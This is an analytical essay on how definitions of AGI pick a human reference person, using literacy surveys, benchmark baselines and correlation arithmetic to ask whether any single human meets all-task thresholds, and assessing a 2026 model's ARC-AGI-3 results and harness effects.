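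The literacy survey gives a rough check on the formula. The OECD reports that tertiary-educated adults aged 25 to 64 averaged 283 points, compared with 259 for all adults of that age. That 24-point gap is 0.44 SD, which would put the average tertiary-educated adult at about the 67th percentile. Since about 41 percent of adults have that much education, the formula implies a correlation of a little under 0.5. Lowering the bar to upper secondary school roughly halves the gap. The survey found that the 19 percent of adults below that bar averaged 207 points, so everyone else must have averaged about 271, which is only 0.22 SD above the whole population.

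The two groups also overlap in the survey. Some 13 percent of tertiary-educated adults could not cope with a long text that contained some distracting information, while 12 percent of those without upper secondary education could handle dense or lengthy texts. A random educated person has the same advantage whether schooling makes people more able or able people stay in school longer.

For most abilities, the percentile a definition sets probably matters more than whether it compares AI with educated people or with everyone. The 90th percentile of a population is 1.28 SD above its median, more than twice the 0.58 SD gap in the worked example. Beating 90 percent of random adults would therefore be much harder for an AI than beating half of educated adults.

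Nearly all schools teach literacy and nearly all adults use it, so a correlation near 0.5 may not hold for other abilities. The correlation is probably higher for knowledge of chemistry or history, which people mostly learn in school, and lower for skills like following a conversation or judging where a ball will land.

### What different people score on AI tests

Human scores on the tests that AI developers use fit that guess. The table shows some of the human baselines that the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, compiled from other organisations' reports.

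| Test | What it asks | Who took it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | Crowd workers | 34.5% |
| | | Experts (an estimate) | 89.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry | People with or working towards PhDs in other fields | 21.9% |
| | | People with or working towards PhDs in the right field | 69.7% and 81.2% |
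| MATH | Competition mathematics | One computer science PhD student | 40% |
| | | A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 90% |
| SimpleBench | Common-sense questions, many with a trick | Nine non-specialists | 83.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Working out the hidden rule in coloured grids | Crowd workers | 77% |
| VPCT | Predicting where a ball in a drawing will end up | Three volunteers | 100% |

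The MMLU gap is larger after correcting for guessing. Each question has four options, so someone who knew nothing would get about 25 percent by luck. If people answer correctly when they know and guess when they don't, a score of 34.5 percent means knowing about 13 percent of the answers, and 89.8 percent means knowing about 86 percent. Both scores are uncertain. The lower one comes from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for small payments and may have hurried. The higher one is an estimate based on the results of students at the 95th percentile, and no group of experts took the whole test. The list has no MMLU score for ordinary graduates, who would presumably fall between the two.

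GPQA Diamond shows how little general education helps with specialist questions. The non-specialists were about as educated as people get, yet they did worse than random guessing, which would have scored 25 percent. Part of this result comes from the test's design, because the Diamond set keeps only questions that specialists got right and most non-specialists got wrong, which widens the gap between the two groups. On the full set of questions, specialists got about 65 percent and non-specialists 34 percent, even though the non-specialists could search the web and spent over half an hour on a typical question. The 81.2 percent comes from the specialists whose correct answers helped decide which questions to keep. The 69.7 percent comes from a separate group that OpenAI recruited, so it is the fairer figure for a specialist.

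Ordinary people already score near the top on SimpleBench and VPCT. Nobody on the list gave either test to specialists, and VPCT, which involves a ball rolling down a ramp, has no obvious specialists. More education could add at most about 16 points on SimpleBench and nothing on VPCT. The SimpleBench score comes from nine people and the VPCT score from three, and neither group is likely to be a random sample of any country's adults. The scores show that the tasks are easy for people, but they can't be used to estimate percentiles.

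Schooling and specialisation matter a lot for tests of knowledge and much less for perception and common sense. A definition of AGI based on a random educated person is therefore harder to meet than one based on a random person, mainly because the educated person knows more. Knowledge is also where AI systems tend to be strongest.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab got a strange result when it tried to place people on a single scale of ability. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI had built the scale to rank AI models and tests together, so it rates a test as hard if AI models do badly on it. When the lab included all 38 tests, the average human ranked above the domain experts. This happened because the ordinary people had mostly taken common-sense tests, on which AI models do badly, while the experts had taken science tests. After the lab dropped eight tests that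 are easy for people and hard for AI, experts ranked highest, followed by skilled generalists and then average people, as expected. The lab also warns that most groups had only two to four scores each. Its ranking makes sense for technical and scientific questions, but it does not show that an expert is better than an ordinary person at everything.

### When the "human" is a group

Some human baselines are the scores of a group working together, or of several people whose answers the testers combined. For ARC-AGI-1, the lab's list gives 77 percent for crowd workers and 98 percent for a "human panel", which gets credit for a puzzle if at least two participants solved one or more parts of it within their first two attempts. The list also gives 98 percent for science and engineering graduates, but sources differ on whether that is a panel's score or an individual's. An AI that scores 85 percent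 has beaten the typical crowd worker but not the panel, and either result could be reported as a comparison with "humans".

Majority votes cause the same problem. The human scores on several common-sense tests, such as 95.6 percent on HellaSwag and 94 percent on WinoGrande, come from the majority answer of several crowd workers. If five people each get a question right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, at least three of them will be right 94 percent of the time. In practice people tend to miss the same questions, so voting raises the score by less, but a majority-vote score of 94 percent still suggests that a typical individual scored lower. That makes it too high a threshold for matching a random person.

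Epoch AI found out how much this can matter when it organised a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for FrontierMath, its test of very difficult mathematics. About forty exceptional undergraduates and subject specialists took part in eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours and an internet connection to solve 23 problems. The average team solved 19 percent of the problems, and 35 percent were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, solved 22 percent of the same problems, which was more than the average team but less than the teams combined.

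The average team's score is probably too low, because no team had specialists in all four of the advanced subjects. The combined score is probably too high, because the teams together had eight attempts at each problem and the AI had one. Epoch AI also reweighted the results to match the mix of easy and hard problems in the full test, which raised the two human scores to about 30 and 52 percent. It doubted this adjustment because the same method would have given o4-mini 37 percent on the full test, and o4-mini actually scored 19 percent. Epoch AI's best guess for the human baseline was between 30 and 50 percent. None of these numbers applies to a random person or a random educated person, since most people in either group would probably solve none of the problems.

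*Have We Reached AGI?* (Akpan, 2024) makes a worse mistake by comparing AI models' MMLU scores, around 86 percent, with the share of American adults who have a bachelor's degree, 37 percent. It concludes that the models significantly outperformed the human benchmark, but that share doesn't measure how many questions people would answer correctly. If every American adult earned a degree, the benchmark would rise to 100 percent and no AI could beat it.

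### Educated, trained and specialist

Schooling doesn't teach people how to do most particular tasks, which is why Ngo compares AI with experts. A history graduate might not know how to play chess or process payroll, but this reflects a lack of training and has little to do with how educated or able the graduate is.

One proposal for defining AGI deals with this by comparing the AI with the median person after a month of training in the task. This person would fall between the educated adult and the specialist. After a month, someone new to chess would know the rules, avoid the worst blunders and beat other beginners, but would still lose easily to a tournament player. A month of payroll training might be enough to do most of the ordinary work.

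A month of training helps most when a task consists mainly of rules and procedures. Computer science students scored 72.4 percent on OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer programs, without knowing the software, according to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's list. A few weeks with the programs would probably have raised that score. But the physicists who failed the chemistry questions in GPQA could not have become chemists in a month. In surgery, law or research mathematics, an educated person with a month of training is still much closer to an untrained one than to a specialist.

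Educated people's skills vary with what they studied. In the OECD survey, tertiary-educated adults who had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics averaged 304 in numeracy, against 285 for those who had studied other subjects, a gap of about a third of an SD. In literacy they were only 6 points ahead. The educated population therefore includes people with different strengths, and its median on any one subject mostly reflects people who studied something else.

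The month's training makes the comparison fairer and closer to real work, since employers usually hire someone with a general education and teach them the job. It also tests whether an AI can learn, if the AI gets the same instruction as the people. A system that can't retain new material from one day to the next would gain little from a month of lessons unless its developers retrained it.

The choice of a month is arbitrary, though, and hard to improve on. If people instead trained for as long as each task normally requires, a doctor would spend years in medical school and a payroll clerk perhaps a few weeks. The trained person would then be the same as the skilled adult in the scale of Morris and colleagues, and the proposal would add nothing to theirs. A fixed training time keeps the two definitions distinct, but it leaves the trained person good at some tasks and very bad at others.

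Training also makes the baseline expensive. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, so training 300 people in one task for a month at $20 an hour would cost about $960,000 in wages, and a hundred tasks would cost about $96 million. The testers would still have to name the population they recruited from, because people gain different amounts from the same lessons. Across the countries in the OECD survey, roughly one adult in four struggles with basic written information and would gain much less from a month of written instruction.

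## Could any single human match the reference person at all cognitive tasks?

An AI that equals the median person on a single task has an even chance of beating a random person at it, so it hardly matters whether a definition uses the median person or a random one. The choice matters a great deal when the definition covers "all tasks", because people are good at different things, and a median worked out separately for each task doesn't describe any particular person.

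### What "all" can mean

A definition that asks an AI to match "a person" at all cognitive tasks could mean any of these:

- Testers draw one adult at random, say a bus driver from Leeds, and the AI has to equal this driver at everything the driver can do.
- The AI has to equal the median adult at every task. The comparison person then changes with the task, because the median speller and the median map-reader are different people.
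- The AI has to equal the best human at every task, so it faces a world champion at chess and a leading tax lawyer at tax law.

The usual wording rarely makes clear which of these a writer means. In *the easiest way to achieve artificial general intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng takes AGI to mean AI "that can carry out any intellectual task that a human can". This is a modest requirement if "a human" is an ordinary person, but if it means that at least one human can do the task, the AI has to read Sumerian and prove theorems in algebraic geometry. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to "a well-educated adult", which sounds like one person, but their pass marks describe a composite.

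Ng's own proposed test comes closer to comparing AI with a single person, because it uses a real professional who has weaknesses. In *how to test for artificial general intelligence* (2026), he suggests that a judge design several days of work tasks, including a period of training, for a test subject who is either a computer or a skilled professional.

No single human can match the best human at each task, because the best chess player is not also the best tax lawyer. Answering the question for the other two versions of the reference person takes some arithmetic.

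### How many people reach the median at everything?

If ten abilities were unrelated, half of all people would be at or above the median on the first, a quarter on both the first and second, and so on. The share at or above the median on all ten would be (1/2)^10, or one person in 1,024.

Real abilities tend to go together, which makes all-round competence more common. If every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, the share who reach the median on all n of them is 1/(n + 1), or one in eleven for ten abilities. The proof takes two lines:

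1. Write each ability as Z + E, where Z is a general ability that helps the person with everything and E is a separate knack for that one ability. If Z and every E come from the same bell curve, each pair of abilities correlates 0.5.
2. A person beats the median on an ability when Z + E is above zero, which means that Z is larger than −E. For n abilities, Z and the n values of −E are n + 1 independent draws from one bell curve, and the chance that Z is the largest is 1/(n + 1).

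For other correlations, the share is E[Φ(Z√(ρ/(1−ρ)))^n], a formula that *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex of a simplex* (Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo, 2020) uses for a problem in pure mathematics. Here ρ is the correlation, Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x, and E[...] is the average over all people. Someone with general ability Z has a Φ(Z√(ρ/(1−ρ))) chance of reaching the median on any one ability, and raising this to the power n gives their chance of reaching it on all n. The table gives the results for ten abilities.

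| Correlation between each pair of abilities | People at or above the median on all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 27 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 6 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 |

The share of people who match the reference person at every ability also falls as the list of abilities gets longer. If the correlation between abilities is 0.5, one person in 101 would match at all of a hundred abilities. Definitions of AGI usually refer to tasks, and there are far more than a hundred tasks, though many are so similar that they test the same ability.

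Test results also suggest that few people reach the median in every cognitive ability. *Improving the Methodology for Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment in Intellectually High-Functioning Adults* (Iverson and Karr, 2021) analysed the scores of 730 American adults who reported no psychiatric, neurological or developmental disorder. The adults took five short tests: holding items in mind, remembering the order of pictures, comparing patterns quickly, ignoring distractions and switching between rules. Only 11.9 percent scored at or above the median for their age on all five. That figure would have been about 3 percent if the five abilities were unrelated, and about 17 percent if every pair correlated at 0.5. The result suggests a correlation of around 0.3, at which only one person in 27 would reach the median on all of ten such tests. These figures probably understate how many people are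 good all-rounders, because short tests are noisy and a capable person can score below the median by chance.

Among people with at least 16 years of education, 17.8 percent reached the median on all five tests, compared with 9.2 percent of those with exactly 12 years and 4.4 percent of those with fewer. Even among the 73 people whose vocabulary and reading scores put them in roughly the top tenth of adults, only 28.8 percent did. So a random educated person would usually score below the general population's median on at least one of the five tests, and matching the median educated person on all five would be harder still.

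Most people have a weak spot. Iverson and Karr found that 62 percent of the 730 adults scored in the bottom quarter on at least one of the five tests. In *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults*, which covers six tests of skills such as planning, 96 percent of people had best and worst scores more than one SD apart, and 52 percent had a gap of more than two SD, the distance from the 16th percentile to the 84th.

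The US Air Force met the same problem with clothing. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) used body measurements of 4,063 flying personnel, collected in 1950, to check how many were close to average on ten measurements. He defined close to average as roughly the middle 30 percent. Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were of about average height. Of those, 302 also had an average chest, and 143 of these also had an average sleeve length. Only 28 men were left after the fifth measurement, and none after the tenth. Daniels concluded that designing for the average man meant designing for someone who did not exist. Being close to average is harder than being at least average, so this result is more extreme than the one for mental tests, but a person who is at the median on every task is similarly fictional.

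Definitions that compare AI with skilled adults are even harder for any one human to meet. Suppose one adult in five has a given skill, such as programming or translating from French. Half of them, or one adult in ten, are at or above the skilled median. If ten such skills were unrelated, one person in ten billion would reach the skilled median in all of them, and there are only about eight billion people. The true proportion could be lower, because learning one skill takes time away from learning others.

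### Matching one random person is harder than it sounds

Equalling one randomly drawn person at everything is harder for an AI than equalling the median at everything, because almost everyone is better than the median at something. It sounds like the least demanding of the three versions because one human, the person drawn, passes by definition.

A person who is ordinary at nearly everything may still excel at one thing, as a bus driver may know the streets of Leeds better than almost anyone. If ten abilities correlate 0.5 with one another, an AI exactly at the median on all ten would match a random person at everything only if that person were at or below the median on all ten, which happens one time in eleven. To have an even chance, the AI would have to be at about the 86th percentile on every ability, because that is where a typical person's best ability falls. With a hundred abilities,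 the figure rises to about the 96th percentile.

The chance that one random person equals or beats another at all ten abilities is also one in eleven. In nine out of eleven pairs, each person is better than the other at one or more abilities.

A definition that refers to "a random educated person" and "all tasks" needs to specify whether testers would compare the AI with one randomly drawn person throughout or draw a new person for each task. If they draw a new person each time, having an even chance of matching that person on each task is the same as reaching the median on each task. Most writers probably intend this version, which is also easier for an AI to meet.

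### Averaging and requiring each ability

Much of the difficulty comes from requiring a person to pass on every ability separately. The next table shows how many people would pass under different rules, again assuming ten abilities that correlate at 0.5. The number of abilities on which someone beats the median is then equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, so the middle rows are easy to calculate.

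| Rule | People who pass |
|---|---|
| Average score across the ten is at or above the median person's average | 1 in 2 |
| Median or better on at least six of the ten | 5 in 11 |
| Median or better on at least nine | 2 in 11 |
| Median or better on all ten | 1 in 11 |
| 90th percentile or better on all ten | About 1 in 600 |

Allowing people to fall short on one ability doubles the number who pass. The effect was even larger in Iverson and Karr's data, where 33.6 percent of people reached the median on at least four of the five tests, almost three times as many as reached it on all five. Replacing "all" with "virtually all" therefore lowers the threshold a great deal.

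The same choice appears in *The Relativity of AGI*, which gives two formal ways to sum up an agent's performance over a collection of tasks. One is the average. The other is the highest level that the agent reaches on all but a small share of the tasks, and the person applying the formula chooses that share. Suppose an AI scores 95 on ninety tasks and 10 on the remaining ten. Its average is 86.5. Under the second method, its score is 95 if the worst 10 percent of tasks are left out, but 10 if only the worst 5 percent are.

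An average lets a system make up for what it cannot do with what it does extremely well, especially if the tasks include things that no person can do. Yampolskiy (2020) remarked in *Human ≠ AGI* that the AI of the day, combined into one system, was arguably already smarter than any human on average over all possible problems. Almost nobody in 2020 thought that machines could do what people do, so that average is clearly the wrong measure for this purpose. An average over abilities that people use is much more reasonable, though it can still hide a disabling weakness.

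### Is a definition that most people fail a bad definition?

Some people conclude from this that the strict definitions don't capture general intelligence, because humans are the standard example of it and a test that most humans fail measures something else. They also worry that a threshold that sounds human-level but that only a genius could meet makes AGI seem far away, so the public may miss how much AI can already do.

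Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a version of this case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*. They argue that nobody expects a person to know everything or master every field, so nobody should expect it of a machine. An article by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, where the team worked, describes the three levels of evidence they consider. The lowest is basic literacy and conversation. The next is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at an academic olympiad or solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans ever achieve. They judge that the best large language models (LLMs) already meet the first two. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

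The argument about fairness is right that missing the median on at least one of ten abilities doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, since about nine people in ten would do the same. But a person who misses the median is usually somewhat below average, while an AI can be worse than nearly every healthy adult, as GPT-5 was at forming lasting memories.

A definition could take this into account by setting a floor instead of a median. In Iverson and Karr's sample, 91 percent of people scored above the 2nd percentile on all five tests. Requiring a system to score above that level on every ability would admit most healthy people and still exclude an AI with severe amnesia. The floor would need to be lower if there were more tests, because the chance of one very bad score would be higher. The rule would also exclude people with brain injuries or intellectual disabilities, so it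 would be wrong to call it a test of intelligence in general. For testing whether an AI has the usual range of human abilities, though, it is better than the median rule or the average.

Philosophers raised a different objection when Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reported the Nature article. Chen and colleagues say that we judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, and should judge machines the same way. Tim Maudlin replied that a big enough table of stored answers could produce the same responses without any intelligence. When a person answers well, we also know that a human brain produced the answer, and he thinks this is legitimate evidence. Under a definition based on performance, how a system produces its answers matters only for predicting how it will do on untested tasks. A person who can explain a contract can almost certainly remember the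 next day that they explained it, but testers have to check whether an AI can.

Opponents of a modest definition argue that it misses what made people care about AGI. Most people will never design a vaccine, prove a new theorem or find a flaw in a widely used cipher, and abilities like these transform economies or put humanity at risk. On this view, writers who warned about AGI had such abilities in mind, so using the word for a system at the level of an average person will mislead readers. Ng has a similar worry. If somebody adopts an easier definition and the media announce that AI has met it, he expects the public to keep understanding the term in its older, grander sense.

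The best reply is that a single extraordinary ability can be dangerous or useful without the others. Yampolskiy, who is very worried about AI, says that an AI can be dangerous without being general if it beats humans in a few strategic domains. A system that could design a pathogen would be a threat even if it could do little else. So the argument from consequences supports watching closely for expert ability in particular fields. It gives much weaker support to a definition that requires expert ability in every field, because the most serious consequences could arrive well before an AI met that definition.

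Ordinary abilities also matter more in a machine than in a person. A person who is average at everything can do only one job at a time, but an AI that reached the skilled median at every office task could do the work of typical employees in every office at once, as far as computing power allowed. Because employers divide work among people with different skills, the median-at-every-task threshold is useful for predicting effects on jobs even if no single person meets it, but it is a poor test of whether an individual mind is intelligent.

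### Should people be the measure at all?

A third group thinks both sides are wrong to use humans as the standard. Yampolskiy defines a general intelligence as an agent that can learn anything that any other agent can learn. He lists things people cannot learn but specialised AI programs could already do in 2020, such as telling from a retinal scan whether someone smokes, or working out a password from the sound of typing. Humans therefore fail his definition, and a "human-level" AI would fail it too. He imagines a company presenting such an AI that cannot multiply 317 by 913, and explaining that most people can't either.

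The scene treats the human level as a ceiling, but definitions of AGI ask a system to match or exceed the reference person, so an AI with the abilities of a typical adult and a working calculator would meet them. A more serious problem is that perhaps nothing could satisfy the definition. One of Yampolskiy's examples comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Imagine a device that scrambles the million nerve fibres from a baby's eye in a fixed but random way. LeCun thinks the child would never learn to see properly, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. Many image-recognition programs rely on the same assumption and would also struggle. A program without it could cope better with scrambled pictures but would usually learn more slowly from normal ones. Every learner relies on assumptions that help it learn some problems faster but make it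 worse at others.

Yampolskiy also concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, but he is wrong that this settles how quickly AI would go from one to the other. If AGI means an agent that can learn anything learnable, no time passes between the two by definition, but that definition doesn't determine how long AI would take to go from equaling an ordinary adult to far surpassing all experts.

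*The Relativity of AGI* makes a more careful objection, that a system can be general only relative to a stated set of tasks, a stated mix of those tasks, a way of scoring them and limits on time and computing power. A small change in the mix can then make a system lose its status as AGI. This is a serious problem for rules that require success on all tasks, because a system can lose its status when one new task that it fails is added. It is a much smaller problem for rules that use an average. If scores run from 0 to 1, replacing 1 percent of the tasks can move the average by at most 0.01, so only a system very close to the threshold would be affected. Testers can also state the tasks, scoring and limits, as the paper asks.

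The paper also gives a mathematical result that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. This is because AGI is a property of how an agent behaves across many tasks, and no general procedure can determine such properties from a program's code. Testing can still provide good evidence about a particular system, as it does for surgeons and pilots.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-authored, uses chess to show how human standards can mislead. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant because other people are so bad at chess, yet an ordinary computer can easily beat him. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied to LeCun's side that human brains are still general because, with enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything a computer can. The paper counters that people have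 so little time, memory and attention that they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both statements can be true, but what a brain could do with unlimited resources doesn't help us decide what a real AI must do. Nor does anyone need an AI to solve random problems that no one has a reason to care about.

The paper's alternative is an AI "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and also able to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. It does not define "useful". This definition still compares AI with humans, and in the most demanding way, since exceeding humans at any human task means beating the best person at each one. The difference is that the AI must be able to learn each task but need not already know it.

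That change is an improvement, and several other researchers have proposed it. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. If two students reach the same level of French, one after 50 hours and the other after 500, the first will probably learn Japanese faster. A definition like this handles dentistry well, because neither the AI nor the people it is compared with would need to be dentists already.

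Chen and colleagues reject learning speed as a requirement. Daily Nous quotes their example of a chess master who took ten years to reach a level that another player reached in one, but who plays just as well. The example shows that slow learning need not stop an AI from doing a familiar task well. It leaves open how the AI would handle an unfamiliar one, and much human work consists of handling things for the first time. Elisa Freschi, one of the commenters, makes the related point that an infant learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the language that a model needs.

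Learning-based definitions still need someone to compare the AI with. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with limited resources, then says that an AGI must adapt at least as generally as a human scientist. Most people are not scientists, so this definition may exclude most of humanity too. His way of ranking systems also has the problem of "all", because it counts one system as more adaptable than another only if it can complete every task the other can and more besides. This rule cannot rank two people who can each do something the other can't. If people had ten abilities that correlated 0.5, it would fail to rank more than four pairs in five.

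Matching the median person at everything is still hard if we measure how fast people learn instead of what they already know. Someone who picks up languages quickly may be slow at mathematics. If learning speeds in any two of ten subjects have a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven learns all ten at least as fast as the median learner. Testing how fast an AI learns would tell us more about how it would handle unfamiliar work than testing what it already knows, but the test's designers would still have to choose which learners to compare it with, which subjects to include and how many of them the AI may fail.

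## Which thresholds have today's AI systems reached?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported his prediction that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to "about this time", and possibly to this model. Android Authority noted that OpenAI itself was not officially calling Astra AGI.

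Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said "we're into the AGI era now", but thought the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". He said that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2026) and promised 400,000 more (The Next Web, 2026). Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. It was Huang's second such declaration of the year (TechSpot, 2026), after he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had achieved AGI. R&D World called his working definition modest because it required only an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents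 building Nvidia at zero.

Neither Brockman nor Huang named a reference person, a set of tasks or a test. The AGI Society, which is associated with an AGI research conference and journal, responded on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It noted that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI, so it compared Astra's published results with a long list of tests proposed since Turing's. For Turing's test and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain, it found evidence only about earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' achievements. OpenAI's proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a more capable internal model, and Astra formalised and checked it.

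Brockman's and Huang's claims are too vague to test, but Astra's results can be compared with each threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so Astra's scores probably understate what the best systems could do by December 2026.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 has the clearest human baseline of the results OpenAI advertised at the launch. It is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. The ARC Prize foundation, which makes the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the players who finished it.

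ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra beat that baseline on 96 percent of levels and used 51.7 percent fewer actions per level on average. The median for each level leaves out people who gave up on it, so the baseline is a little better than the median person, and Astra's result is slightly more impressive than it looks. Progress was also very fast. A few months earlier, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

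ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, which would solve games only after a lot of extra exploring. It now says that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

The comparison counts only actions inside the game, not the training that came before. The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn better from it. Companies don't train models like Astra that way. People are also still cheaper. ARC Prize paid its players about $13 for each game attempted and another $5 for each one completed. Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough to pay people to finish about a thousand games.

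ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and the foundation points out that the real world is much more complex and open-ended.

### Why the harness changes the answer

Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. A harness is the software around a model that controls its inputs, memory and access to tools.

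A language model has no memory of earlier requests, so at each turn of a game the harness sends it the current position and whatever the harness has kept from earlier turns. The model replies with its next action. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps the notes the model writes for itself. The other harness, an adapter for OpenAI's models, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the model's context window.

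Suppose the model works out on turn 12 that a door opens only after the player has touched two switches in the right order. With the adapter, the reasoning behind that discovery is still available on turn 13, but with the standard harness, the model has to work out the rule again unless it wrote it down clearly.

The adapter made more difference than extra thinking. With reasoning off, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter, 34 points more than in the standard harness with reasoning at its maximum. On the games it solved in both setups, it processed 49 percent less text with the adapter. Other models can gain as much from a change of harness. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to clearing every level.

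The right harness depends on what is being compared. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models because it treats them all alike. Under it, Astra scored 62.7 percent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent, although many reports compare the 7.8 with Astra's 99.9. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with a person, because the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Any developer can also use the features the adapter relies on. A third setup is less fair to the human players because it let Astra write its own programs, including a maze solver for one game, while they had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

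### A random person

There is a strong case that AI has passed a random person on most cognitive tasks. Judges in a 2025 Turing test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the real humans, according to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego. AI also knows far more than most people do, and on ARC-AGI-3 it can learn a simple new game faster than most people who finish it. The choice of population matters little here, because Astra's strengths are large enough to pass the threshold in any country.

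The case is much weaker if the definition requires all cognitive tasks. Early in 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, listed things that the best models did worse than almost all humans:

- managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to redecorate a bathroom
- handling what they see, including simple web navigation and piloting a drone
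- dealing with people who are trying to cheat them, for example while running a vending machine
- learning from experience over more than about a week, and judging how sure they are of a statement

Web navigation no longer belongs on the list, because using a computer is one of Astra's main strengths. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, still expects gaps, and told Information Age that he would eat his hat if there weren't something trivial that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Legg proposed searching for such gaps, but nobody appears to have published a systematic search for Astra.

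It is most likely to turn up a problem with long-term memory, for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points. Astra has a better workaround than earlier models. When a long coding session reached the limit on how much text an older model could consider at once, the model had to summarise its work, and each summary could lose details such as why a fix had failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature that lets the new model keep notes across these breaks and search the earlier session, including details missing from its notes.

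Brockman told Stratechery that it doesn't matter much whether a system's memory is built into the model or kept in a scratchpad, and that scratchpads have worked surprisingly well. This is convincing for facts, but less so for skills that are hard to put into words. A person who meets twenty new colleagues remembers most of them the next day, and a system with good notes can look all of them up. But an editor who has worked with the same novelist for six months develops a feel for what the novelist wants, and notes preserve only what somebody could write down. None of the tests in OpenAI's launch tables measures whether Astra improves at a job over weeks.

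### A random educated person

Raising the threshold from a random person to a random educated person makes little difference to whether today's AI systems reach it, because the higher threshold mostly requires more knowledge. Astra scored 96.0 percent on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, well above even the baseline for human specialists. An AI that can match a random person at everything would therefore probably match a random educated person at nearly everything too. Whether a system reaches either threshold depends on its long-term memory.

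Results from the two frameworks designed for this threshold do not yet show whether today's AI systems have reached it. Burnell and colleagues launched a contest in March 2026 on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, to get outsiders to build the tests their protocol needs. They do not seem to have published any results comparing AI systems with their sample of adults. No one seems to have graded a 2026 model on the ten abilities in the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, on which GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

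Other tests give a rough idea of what a regrading would find. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, from AI Frontiers, lists seven abilities on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 lost many points. Astra has clearly improved at reasoning, given its ARC-AGI-3 result and its score of 95.0 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It also scored 92.7 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right place on a computer screen, so its vision is probably better, at least for screens.

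The evidence on working memory is mixed. Astra scored between 96 and 100 percent on OpenAI's test of finding items in very long texts. But The Next Web reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, found it worse than its predecessor at reasoning over long texts. OpenAI's launch tables include no results for hearing or for speed on simple mental tasks. Astra would probably score well above 57 but lose most or all of the points for storage, since outside tools are switched off for that test.

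Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026, before Astra existed, that AI already has human-level intelligence. They also address errors, and say that false memories and biases don't disqualify people, so a tendency to make things up should not disqualify machines. They think company leaders distort the debate by demanding perfect reliability or instant learning, which matter more for profits than for intelligence.

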